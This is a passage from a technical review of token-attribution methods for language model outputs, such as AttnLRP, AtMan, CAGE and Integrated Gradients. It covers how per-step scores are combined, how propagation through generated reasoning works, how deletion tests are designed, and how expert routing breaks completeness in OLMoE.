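Miglani and colleagues provide a real example. They gave a language model the text "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and examined the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Their table and code use "Dave" instead of "David". Using sampled Shapley values, they estimated how each fact affected each interest. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores:

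| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golfing and hiking, and the largest sum of absolute values. Its signed sum is the closest to zero because it made golfing more likely and the other two interests less likely, and these effects nearly cancelled. "Lawyer" has the highest signed sum but only the fourth-highest sum of absolute values.

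The signed sum is suited to testing whether a fact made this combination of interests more likely. The absolute sum is better for finding facts that affected individual words, but it accumulates noise. If a token's score is randomly 0.1 or −0.1 at each of 200 steps, the absolute values add up to 20, while the signed scores typically add up to between −1.4 and 1.4. Absolute sums over long answers can therefore rank a token highly because it had many tiny, meaningless scores.

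Some methods, including PA-LRP and the gradient version of rollout by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, discard negative values internally, so their per-step maps do not sum to the map for the combined logits, even if the analyst keeps every sign. Chefer's method would not be additive even without this step, because it multiplies gradients by relevances and both depend on the target. Starting from two logits at once therefore produces cross terms that combine one token's gradient with the other's relevance.

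This affects the comparisons in the AtMan paper, where Deiseroth and colleagues averaged the scores when a label had several tokens. For AtMan, the average equals the map for the mean loss, but for Chefer's method it generally differs from the map for the tokens' mean logit. Both maps are usable, but the averaging has a clear meaning only for AtMan.

Gradient methods raise the same issue within each token, because they give it a score for every entry in its embedding vector. Adding these scores preserves signs and linearity, but taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) does not. For example, if a token's scores are (3, −4) at one step and (−3, 4) at the next, the two norms add up to 10, but the norm of the summed vector is zero. Sarti and colleagues used the L2 norm in their translation experiments, which is probably why every score in the Dutch example is positive.

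### Logits or log-probabilities

Adding up logits and adding up log-probabilities give different target scores. At each step,

$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \ell_t[y_t] - \log\sum_v e^{\ell_t[v]}$$

The last term depends on every token in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with a logit of 12 for the chosen token and 10 for the other. Removing a word from the prompt lowers these to 11 and 7. The chosen token's logit falls by 1, so the removed word seems to have supported it. But the chosen token's probability rises from 88% to 98%, because the other token's logit falls by 3. Measured by log-probability, the removed word had made the chosen token less likely.

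The choice also changes how much each step contributes to the sum. AttnLRP starts with four times as much relevance for a token with a logit of 20 as for one with a logit of 5. But the model may give the token with the logit of 5 a probability near 1 and the other a much lower one, because a token's probability depends on the gaps between its logit and the other logits at that step.

AttnLRP normally explains logits and AtMan explains log-probabilities, so their whole-answer maps explain different target scores even if we sum the per-step scores over the same tokens. Achtibat and colleagues left out the final softmax for every method in their comparison except AtMan, which needs it. We would have to measure how much the difference in target score changes the rankings.

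### What the software returns

Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, combines the results of the separate steps into one table for the whole sequence but keeps the scores for each generated token separate. For models with a separate encoder, users can also score the generated prefix. According to Inseq's *Attribution Methods*, this option is off by default, so the default table has columns only for the source text.

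Sarti and colleagues call aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step". Their library can merge scores for parts of words into scores for whole words, merge the scores for a token's embedding entries into one score, and apply such steps in sequence. The order matters if one step is a norm. Suppose a word has two parts with score vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Adding the vectors gives (0, 8), which has a norm of 8. Taking the norms first gives 5 and 5, which add up to 10.

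Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, can return both a whole-answer map and a table of per-token scores. For feature ablation and Shapley values, each time Captum runs a changed prompt, it records the log-probability of each answer token and the total. The same runs supply both results, and the columns of the table add up to the whole-answer map. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, two other perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, return only the whole-answer map.

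Captum can also explain probabilities instead of log-probabilities, but then the columns no longer add up to the score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.25. If changing the prompt lowers the token probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the answer's probability falls to 0.12. The token probabilities fall by a total of 0.3, but the answer's probability falls by only 0.13.

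For gradient methods, Captum explains one answer token at a time and discards the scores for earlier answer tokens, so its table covers only the prompt.

Users who supply their own target text to Captum can list tokens to skip, such as punctuation. Its published source code removes these tokens from the target before running the model, so they also disappear from the context of later predictions. If we skip the commas in "golf, hiking, and cooking", the model predicts "hiking" straight after "golf", and we get scores for a different answer from the one we wanted to explain. Keeping the full answer and leaving out the comma rows afterwards avoids this.

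### What recent papers do

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) average AttnLRP maps over an answer. At each step, for up to 100 tokens, they attribute the logit of the token that a Gemma 3 model predicts. They keep only the scores on the original prompt and leave analysis of the scores on generated tokens to future work. The averaged map is the row attribution divided by the number of steps. For a prompt asking whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest, "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" scored highest.

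Their formula describes a separate AttnLRP map for every step, but by linearity, one backward pass from the mean logit gives the same average. This would avoid even more backward passes in the paper's main method, which measures how one prompt token changes another's AttnLRP score. That method requires AttnLRP maps for many versions of the prompt with some tokens masked. For a prompt of $d$ tokens, Baniecki and colleagues set the number of versions at $32(d-1)$, which is 928 for 30 tokens. With 100 answer tokens, separate maps would take 92,800 backward passes, while combined maps would take 928.

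The treatment of signs also affects how Baniecki and colleagues compare their method with plain AttnLRP. To rank pairs of prompt tokens with plain AttnLRP, they add the two signed scores and then take the absolute value. A pair with scores of 4 and −4 therefore gets 0, while adding absolute values would give it 8. They chose this rule because it ranks pairs with cancelling scores lower, and they argue that a method scoring single tokens cannot detect such pairs. The rule is a reasonable way to illustrate this problem, but it also makes plain AttnLRP a weaker competitor and may explain some of their method's advantage in finding human-labelled pairs.

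*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* explains the log-probability of a whole output directly, without using the table. The paper compares the map for a model's multiple-choice answer with the map for the model's written explanation of that answer, which can be up to 400 tokens long. It computes the maps in Captum with either LIME, using 500 perturbed prompts, or a version of Integrated Gradients, using 25 steps.

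The paper compares the maps by cosine similarity and rank correlation, neither of which changes if we divide a map by the length of the text. Its results are therefore the same whether the per-step scores are summed or averaged. However, one map for a 400-token explanation cannot show whether the model used the same evidence throughout or only in one sentence.

The target for a whole answer doesn't have to be a sum over tokens. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns a generated text into a number to be explained, and investigates several. A number that measured how similar a new text is to the original answer, for example, would generally not split into one part per generated token, so there would be no attribution table from which to compute the map.

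### Counting the passes

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, each method needs the following passes with teacher forcing:

| Method | Table of prompt scores | One map for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 200 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| AtMan | 1,001 forward | 1,001 forward |

Rollout needs its single pass to output the attention weights. Each head has a matrix of 1,200 by 1,200 weights, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about 1.5 billion of them. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take up about 3 gigabytes. Averaging the heads as soon as each layer finishes reduces the total to about 92 megabytes.

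Explaining the answer as a whole saves the most computation with AttnLRP, because the full table needs a backward pass for each answer token. The table also includes the columns for the generated prefix, which require no extra computation.

AtMan runs one pass with the original attention and one for each of the 1,000 suppressed prompt tokens, for a total of 1,001. Adding columns for the generated prefix takes another 199 passes, one for each answer token except the last, which comes too late to affect any prediction. Computing only a single map takes just as many passes, because each pass already gives the loss of every answer token. An analyst may as well keep the table of per-step scores and choose how to combine them later.

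AtMan can produce a table with less computation than AttnLRP when the prompt is short and the answer is long. With 100 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens, AtMan needs 101 forward passes for the prompt columns, while AttnLRP needs 1,000 backward passes. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that estimate, AtMan needs less computation whenever the prompt has fewer than twice as many tokens as the answer.

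These counts assume that one forward pass covers the whole answer. By default, Captum's perturbation methods go through the answer one token at a time to imitate generation. Scoring 1,000 prompt tokens by ablation this way would take about 200,000 steps, although most steps process only one new token if the software caches the earlier ones. Captum also has a single-pass option, which is more efficient but may give slightly different logits, according to its documentation.

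Scoring larger pieces of text further reduces the number of forward passes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with coarse units and move to finer ones. If a 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, we could suppress each sentence once and then score the individual tokens in the three highest-ranked sentences. This would take 111 forward passes, including one on the unmodified prompt, instead of 1,001. But a decisive word in a low-scoring sentence would never get its own score.

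## What does a single map miss when generated tokens influence later ones?

Suppose a prompt states that pens come in boxes of 12 and that Ana buys 3 boxes. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. Ana has 36 pens." When it predicts the second "36", it can copy the first, so the prompt's "12" may score low in that token's row of the attribution table. But without "12" in the prompt, the model would probably not have written either "36".

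Row attribution sums the prompt columns for the tokens we want to explain and drops the generated-prefix columns. Walker and Ewetz object that this discards any effect a prompt token has through earlier generated tokens. The loss matters most in step-by-step reasoning, where the final answer depends on intermediate results.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem with AttnLRP. Qwen 3 8B was given questions that required finding several facts in a long text, and it answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it answered directly, AttnLRP's top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens included about 26% of the key ones. With reasoning, the figure fell below 10%. Because the ranking excluded generated tokens, the drop shows that AttnLRP ranked the prompt tokens less accurately, in addition to giving the reasoning a large share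 of the total score.

### How CAGE traces influence back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), uses the whole attribution table, including the generated-prefix columns. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of context token $j$ in the row for generated token $i$, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(S_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(S_{ik}, 0)}$$

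It adds a row of zeros for each prompt token to make the matrix square, then calculates

$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

The first term, $A$, contains the direct influence of each token, $A^2$ contains influence through one generated token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The series ends because every step goes back to an earlier token. To explain part of an answer, CAGE sums the rows of $Y$ for that part and reports the prompt columns.

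Here is an example with two prompt tokens and two generated tokens:

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Generated token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row for generated token 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Row for generated token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution for the second generated token gives prompt token 1 a score of 0.1 and prompt token 2 a score of 0.3, so prompt token 2 ranks first. The remaining 0.6 belongs to the first generated token. CAGE also passes this share back to the prompt, using the first generated token's own attributions of 0.9 to prompt token 1 and 0.1 to prompt token 2. Prompt token 1 then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and prompt token 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Prompt token 1 now ranks first, and the scores add up to 1.

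CAGE is better implemented with the matrix formula, because the formula Walker and Ewetz also give for a single output token, taken literally, covers only paths through one generated token. Suppose a third generated token has shares of 0 and 0.1 for the two prompt tokens, and 0.2 and 0.7 for the two earlier generated tokens. The matrix formula gives the prompt tokens 0.63 and 0.37. The single-token formula gives them 0.25 and 0.33, which reverses their order and doesn't produce the total of 1 that Walker and Ewetz intend.

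Rollout also multiplies matrices whose rows sum to one, and Walker and Ewetz cite it as a precedent for normalising. But rollout uses a different matrix for each layer and traces paths down through the network, while CAGE uses the same matrix repeatedly and traces paths back through the text. We can picture CAGE as a random walk that starts at the explained token, jumps to earlier tokens and stops at the first prompt token it reaches. In deep decoders, rollout pushes all the weight onto the first token. CAGE's propagation does not do this by itself, because the walk can end at any prompt token. But if we filled the table with rollout scores, CAGE would inherit rollout's bias toward the first token.

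CAGE clips and normalises each row separately, so AttnLRP can no longer use a single backward pass for the whole answer, and AtMan must suppress the generated tokens as well as the prompt.

### Part of an answer or all of it

The objection is much stronger when we explain only the end of an answer, because a map of the whole answer already includes the rows for the reasoning. In the example, summing each prompt column over both generated tokens gives 1.0 and 0.4, the same ranking that CAGE produced for the second token alone.

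Row attribution leaves nothing out for some target scores, such as the log-probability of a fixed answer. When we change only the prompt, that log-probability changes by exactly the sum of the changes at each step, as in the earlier AtMan calculation. The first row already includes the first prompt token's effect on the first generated token, so we don't need to count it again in the second.

CAGE counts a prompt token's influence again when it passes through an earlier generated token. For both generated tokens together, the two prompt tokens score 1.54 and 0.46. Of the first prompt token's 1.54, 0.9 comes from its effect on the first generated token, and another 0.54 from that token's influence on the second. These scores could be useful for measuring how often the model relied on a piece of information, but they don't break down the answer's log-probability.

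### The evidence for CAGE

Walker and Ewetz tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They scored sentences rather than tokens, on three datasets:

- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and asks it to list three. The target is two of the listed claims.
- Math contains arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real sentences. The target is the last sentence of the model's answer.
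- MorehopQA asks questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and counting letters in her first name.

The experiments used five base methods to fill the table. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the fall in log-probability. Context length probing (CLP) makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole predicted distribution. ReAGent substitutes text proposed by another language model. The other two are Integrated Gradients and a version of it multiplied by attention weights. The experiments did not include AttnLRP or AtMan, though perturbation takes a similar approach to AtMan.

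The main results below are coverage on Math, averaged over the four models (higher is better), and deletion scores for Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA (lower is better).

| Base method | Coverage, row | Coverage, CAGE | Models improved | Deletion, row | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 3 of 4 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
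| CLP | 0.41 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Perturbation | 0.23 | 0.43 | 4 of 4 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average. Most of the improvement came from ReAGent and perturbation, whose coverage rose by 87% on average, compared with 9% for the other three methods.

The coverage measure has a serious flaw, because a map can get a perfect score without distinguishing real sentences from distractors. The measure counts a real sentence as covered if its share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an equal share among the real sentences. With four real sentences, each must get between 12.5% and 37.5%. In the paper's illustrated example, three distractors alternate with four real sentences. A map that scores all seven equally gives each 14% and gets perfect coverage, while a map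 that gives 70% to the most important real sentence and 10% to each of the other three gets zero. Some of CAGE's improvement may come from this flaw, since CAGE blends the rows of several sentences, which tends to even out the scores.

CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons on the deletion tests, which Walker and Ewetz scored with two measures, RISE and MAS. RISE is the area under the curve as the most important sentences are removed, and MAS also checks whether the size of each score matches the drop. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.185 against 0.184 for CLP on Facts. The comparisons are not independent, because they applied both measures to the same maps, but such a consistent result is still unlikely to be chance.

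### What the deletion test can detect

How much we can learn about indirect influence from these wins depends on which text the deletion test scores. Walker and Ewetz delete prompt sentences and measure the "output probability". Elsewhere they use "output" for the part of the answer being explained, but they also call the result a curve of "generation probability". So the test could score only the explained part or the whole generation.

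If a deletion test scores only the explained part of the answer, the original reasoning stays in place. In the pens example, we could delete "12" from the prompt, but "3 × 12 = 36" would still be in the model's context, so the final "36" would remain easy to predict. Because the test keeps the generated words fixed, it cannot detect influence that works by changing which words the model writes.

Some influence can still travel through the generated positions. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaTrace* that the internal vectors at those positions can change when the prompt changes, even though the text is fixed. But a perturbation method that changes the prompt and keeps the answer fixed already captures this effect in the prompt columns, so if CAGE won on this version of the test, that would not confirm that it had found the missing influence. The result might only show that combining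 several rows reduces noise.

If the test scores the whole generation, deleting "12" lowers the probability of the first "36". This favors CAGE, which ranks "12" highly, over row attribution, which explains only the selected output. A fairer comparison would use the sum of the rows for the whole generation. In the two-token example, that sum ranks the prompt tokens in the same order as CAGE.

Pan and colleagues state that they score the reasoning and answer together. Their method, FlashTrace, traces influence back through the reasoning. Liang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen 3 8B with DeltaTrace, which explains the log-probability of the whole response without tracing from one generated token to another. DeltaTrace had better RISE scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. It scored 0.23 against FlashTrace's 0.35 on a set of mathematics problems, and 0.07 against 0.13 on MoreHopQA.

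DeltaTrace compares a run on the original prompt with one in which end-of-text tokens replace all the words being scored. It then divides the difference in log-probability among those words, keeping both positive and negative effects. The deletion test ends with the same fully masked prompt, which may favour DeltaTrace. The two methods also differ in too many ways to tell from this result whether tracing helps, but it does show that a method can do well on a whole-response deletion test without any propagation between tokens.

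A better way to test the links between reasoning steps is to delete the steps themselves, as Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) do with AttriCoT in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They remove each prompt sentence or reasoning step in turn, measure the log-probability of every later step, and fit a linear model to the changes. To check the scores for a step, they remove the highest-ranked earlier text and measure how far that step's log-probability falls, so the attribution and the test have the same target.

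AttriCoT outperformed its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its scores also suggest that the prompt's direct influence was large for the first steps of an answer, fell as the model built on its own reasoning, and often rose again in the second half. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but they have not confirmed this.

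These tests measure the separate links. To measure the full indirect effect of a prompt sentence, we would have to delete it, let the model write new reasoning many times, and see how often it still reached the same answer. If $r$ is a possible piece of reasoning and $o$ is the final answer, the relevant probability is

$$P(o \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(o \mid x, r)$$

If we delete part of the prompt $x$ and let the model write its reasoning again, both the reasoning and the answer can change. Regenerating the text takes much more computation than re-scoring a fixed text, and it measures the deletion's average effect over many possible lines of reasoning instead of explaining the one the user saw.

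### The assumptions behind propagation

CAGE multiplies a prompt token's influence on a generated token by that generated token's influence on a later one. With perturbation scores, the first number measures a change in the generated token's probability, which does not always change the text, while the second measures what happens when the generated token is missing.

Suppose the model uses greedy decoding, and removing a word from the prompt lowers the probability of "36" from 0.99 to 0.60. The model still writes "36", so the removal doesn't affect later text through this token. Now suppose removing another word lowers the probability of a different token from 0.51 to 0.40 and raises a competitor's to 0.50. The model writes the competitor instead, and the rest of the answer may change completely. Measured by the drop in log-probability, the first word scores 0.50 and the second only 0.24,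 although only removing the second changes which token the model writes.

Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads and do not claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation. They defend linear propagation by noting that many other attribution methods use linear approximations. This is a fair defence of using CAGE to find candidates for further testing, but it does not show that CAGE's scores measure causal effects.

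Normalisation is harder to justify when a generated token barely depends on the context, because it turns tiny scores into large shares, as with the comma in the earlier example. If a later token draws 0.6 of its influence from such a comma, CAGE passes all of that 0.6 back to the prompt, even if the comma's original scores were mostly noise.

The same rule assigns none of the score to what the model learned in training. For a question like the one about bike wheels, which the employment contract could not answer, CAGE would still distribute a total score of 1 over the prompt, as long as each row had at least one positive score. An analyst should therefore keep the original row totals and check them before trusting a propagated map.

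Removing negative scores can also hide indirect support. If a prompt word makes a misleading step less likely, and that step would make the correct answer less likely, the word indirectly makes the correct answer more likely. CAGE deletes both links because their scores are negative. Walker and Ewetz remove negative scores because they can flip signs repeatedly or cancel useful information as they pass through the table.

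They tested the choice on 100 MorehopQA inputs with Qwen 3 8B. These are the RISE deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Version of CAGE | Perturbation | Attention × Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Row attribution, for comparison | 0.241 | 0.364 |
| Clipped and normalised | 0.186 | 0.351 |
| Clipped only | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Neither | 0.214 | 0.354 |

Normalising clearly helps perturbation, but with attention × Integrated Gradients the version without normalisation does slightly better, so the paper's claim that relaxing either rule consistently worsens the results is too strong. The experiment also omits a version that divides by the sum of absolute values, which would keep the signs and prevent the scores from growing without limit, though positive and negative paths could still cancel.

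### Other ways to follow reasoning steps

FlashTrace reduces the computation needed to trace long answers by treating the reasoning tokens as a group. It first attributes the final answer to the prompt and the reasoning. A second pass then attributes the sum of the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first pass. In the two-token example, this gives the same 0.64 and 0.36 as CAGE. With longer reasoning, a single extra pass misses paths through two or more reasoning tokens, although users can add more passes.

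Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace explained a 5,000-token span in less than 20 seconds, while the fastest existing method they tested took more than 38 minutes. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and had a RISE score of 0.128. Tracing every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds and scored 0.116, which is about 10% better. Pan and colleagues describe CAGE as concurrent work that requires too much computation for long texts, and they leave it out of their main comparison.

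AttnLRP could use a similar shortcut with two backward passes. We could start the first from the answer's logits and the second from the reasoning tokens' logits, weighting each by the score its token received in the first pass. Because AttnLRP is linear in its starting relevance, the second pass would give exactly the weighted sum of the separate reasoning rows. We could not clip or normalise each row, so the result would differ from CAGE.

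Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, apply propagation to models that read both images and text. Their method, VTRACE, uses almost the same formula as CAGE:

$$R = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $W$ contains the direct scores and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $W$ equals CAGE's matrix $A$, then $R$ equals $Y$. But VTRACE divides all the scores by the largest one, so the row for a token that depends little on its context still has small scores. VTRACE also allows influence to pass between prompt tokens.

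In one example, Yuan and colleagues looked for the image patches behind an answer that relied on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th out of 176 patches by direct attribution, 51st when they followed only the strongest path and 2nd when they combined all paths, which illustrates that many weak paths can add up. Across six datasets, VTRACE lowered the average RISE deletion score by 18% when it ranked images and text together. Some of that improvement may come from a separate step that balances image scores against text scores.

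*How Does Reasoning Flow?* uses a related graph to decide which tokens get credit when training a model. It treats attention weights between tokens as capacities, much as Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow does with attention weights between layers.

The same problem arises over several turns of a conversation. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an answer to an earlier assistant message, then traces that message to its sources. With base scores from attention, this raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on TauBench, a set of conversations with AI agents.

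Recursion also helped a scorer that searched for text with a similar meaning and did not look inside the model, raising its source recall on TauBench from 39.8% to 76.5%. Much of the benefit in *Tokengeist* may therefore come from following how information moves through a conversation, which can locate the right source without showing how the model used it.

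## How much do the choices of target and eligible tokens change a ranking?

CAGE changes a ranking by passing the generated tokens' scores back to the prompt. A ranking can also change under the same attribution method if the analyst scores a different set of tokens or explains a different number. Nguyen measured this effect in the paper that supplied the three questions about "noir".

### What an attribution contract states

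Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until we state five things, which together he calls an attribution contract. Suppose a model answers a question about planets with "The largest planet is Jupiter", and we want to explain "Jupiter". One possible contract is:

| Term | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target score | The log-probability of "Jupiter" |
| What stays fixed | "The largest planet is" |
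| Output explained | The token "Jupiter" |
| Generation process | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible tokens | The words of the question |

The first and third rows are separate because one output can have several target scores. We could also explain the logit of "Jupiter", or its lead over the logit of "Saturn".

The generation process matters because diffusion language models refine a whole text over a series of steps instead of writing it from left to right. Nguyen would test a map of the prompt's effect on such a model's final output by rerunning the whole series after each change to the prompt. An autoregressive model needs only one teacher-forced pass for each change.

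For autoregressive models he describes three settings:

| Setting | Target score | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned token | $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Prompt only, with the prefix fixed |
| Span-level prompt | $\log P(y \mid x)$ | Prompt only |

The first two settings use the same target score, so if a paper reports only that score, readers cannot tell which question it answers.

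*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) is a clear case of the span-level setting. It scores a prompt token by comparing the probability of the whole response with and without the information in that token:

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)}$$

A language model does not output the lower probability directly, because it cannot process a prompt with an unknown token. In principle, we would have to average over every token that could fill the gap. AtMan's summed loss for a whole answer is the same kind of log ratio, except that AtMan weakens the attention to the token. The two methods can therefore give different scores under the same contract, because its five terms do not specify what it means for a token to be absent.

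Nguyen also sorts existing tools by setting, but some don't fit their categories exactly. He describes Captum as typically scoring the generated prefix, but its gradient methods discard those scores. He places CAGE among methods that explain the probability of the whole answer, although Walker and Ewetz build it from scores in the local setting.

### Why fixing the prefix can reorder the prompt

Nguyen's experiments use Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, which for text can be a set of zero embeddings, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. Along the way it adds up the gradient of the target score $F$:

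$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The exact scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

We restrict the method to the prompt by moving only the prompt's embeddings along the line and leaving the generated prefix at its real values. This changes the points at which we compute the gradients, so it can change the prompt tokens' scores as well as their share of the total.

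A small invented example makes this concrete. Take two prompt tokens, $a$ and $b$, and one generated token, $g$. Each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the target score is

$$F = 3ag + 2b$$

| Integrated Gradients | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tokens eligible | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $g$ held fixed | 3 | 2 | – |

When every token is eligible, $a$ and $g$ share the credit for their product, and $b$ ranks first in the prompt. When $g$ is fixed at 1, all of that credit goes to $a$, which moves ahead of $b$. Both maps add up to 5, and each is correct for its own choice of eligible tokens.

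### The measurements on OLMoE

The main model in the experiments was OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model presented in *OLMoE* (2024). Like Mixtral, it is a mixture-of-experts model. A router sends each token to a few experts in each layer, so only 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active for any one token. The model has 16 layers and uses 8 of 64 experts in each, according to *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025).

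Nguyen gave it 120 questions and explained answers of up to 16 tokens. With the whole context eligible, the attribution divided as follows:

| Part of the context | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Template tokens are the markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The largest share therefore went to formatting. The choice of baseline may explain part of this, because a path from blank embeddings starts with no chat format, so the method credits the markers with adding it.

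The generated prefix received more attribution than the question even though it was short. In a 16-token answer, each token has on average only 7.5 generated tokens before it. Concluding from this that the model relied mainly on its own words and that the question mattered less would be the self-attribution fallacy, which Nguyen illustrated with an invented fact in a summary.

The example with three tokens shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. There, $g$ receives 1.5 of a total of 5, or 30%, which is close to the prefix's share on OLMoE. Yet if we remove both prompt tokens and keep $g$, the target score falls from 5 to 0. A generated token can have a large share because it interacts with the prompt, and the local map cannot distinguish this from a case in which the token contributes on its own. The prompt may also have determined which token the model generated.

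Nguyen next held the prefix fixed and scored the rest of the context. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one. Deleting the prefix columns and rescaling instead would have raised the question's share from 25% to 35% but left the remaining tokens in the same order, so the correlation would have been 1.

He then changed only the target score and got correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. So on this model, the choice of target score changed the ranking at least as much as the choice of eligible tokens did. This surprised me because many papers describe the tokens they score fairly carefully and mention the target score in passing.

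For scale, swapping the first and third of five tokens gives a Spearman correlation (the most common rank correlation) of 0.6. In a longer context, the same value can arise while the top few tokens stay in place, because a rank correlation counts every token's position and many low-scoring tokens may trade places. A figure of 0.63 is therefore a good reason to state which tokens were eligible, but it does not measure how often an analyst would have picked out a different word.

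Two methods can also disagree when the question stays the same, as AttnLRP and leave-one-out did in tests by You and colleagues. Nguyen writes that the methods he discusses are "no longer in conflict" once we name their contracts, but we shouldn't assume the same of every method.

The experiment also covers only one attribution method, short answers and mainly one autoregressive model. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the prefix would be far longer and its share might grow, but answers limited to 16 tokens can't show whether it would. Integrated Gradients also requires choosing a baseline and a number of steps. Arras and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because an analyst with no ground truth has no basis for those choices. Some of the movement in Nguyen's rankings could come from such settings interacting with the change of question, and OLMoE gives a particular reason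 to suspect this.

### Completeness and expert routing

On OLMoE, Integrated Gradients scores often did not add up as completeness requires. Nguyen traced much of the gap, or residual, to the router.

As the input moves from the baseline to its real value, the router can switch experts, and the output then jumps. Suppose a model has one input $x$ and two experts. The first outputs $x$, the second outputs $x + 2$, and the router switches from the first to the second at $x = 0.5$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 however many steps it takes, and leaves out the jump of 2. In OLMoE, a context of 100 tokens involves 1,600 routing decisions at every point on the path, one per token in each layer.

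Nguyen found that the residual fell substantially when he held the routing fixed. In the example, using the second expert throughout makes the output rise from 2 to 3, and the score of 1 accounts for the whole rise. However, we now explain a rise of 1 instead of 3, and the explanation leaves out the router's choice. The contract should therefore list routing among the things held fixed.

By contrast, the residual shrank with more steps when Nguyen tested a masked-diffusion model, which fixes its choices at generation. We would expect this from ordinary approximation error.

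A large residual may not be a good reason to discard a map. Nguyen found that failing the completeness check was a poor guide to how well a map did on deletion tests. The check concerns the total of the scores, while a deletion test depends mainly on their order. If the correct scores for two tokens are 3 and 2, then scores of 2 and 3 pass the completeness check despite being in the wrong order. Scores of 6 and 4 fail it, even though they rank the tokens correctly.

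The same caution applies to AttnLRP's conservation of relevance. You et al. note that in a purely linear network, LRP gives exactly the leave-one-out scores, so both the total and the order are correct. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities, so a correct total no longer guarantees a correct order. Conservation still matters to anyone who wants to read a score as a share of the output.

### Matching the test to the question

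The contract implies Nguyen's rule that deletion tests should perturb only the eligible tokens and re-score the original answer. A test may delete tokens from both the prompt and the prefix in the local setting, but only from the prompt in the other two.

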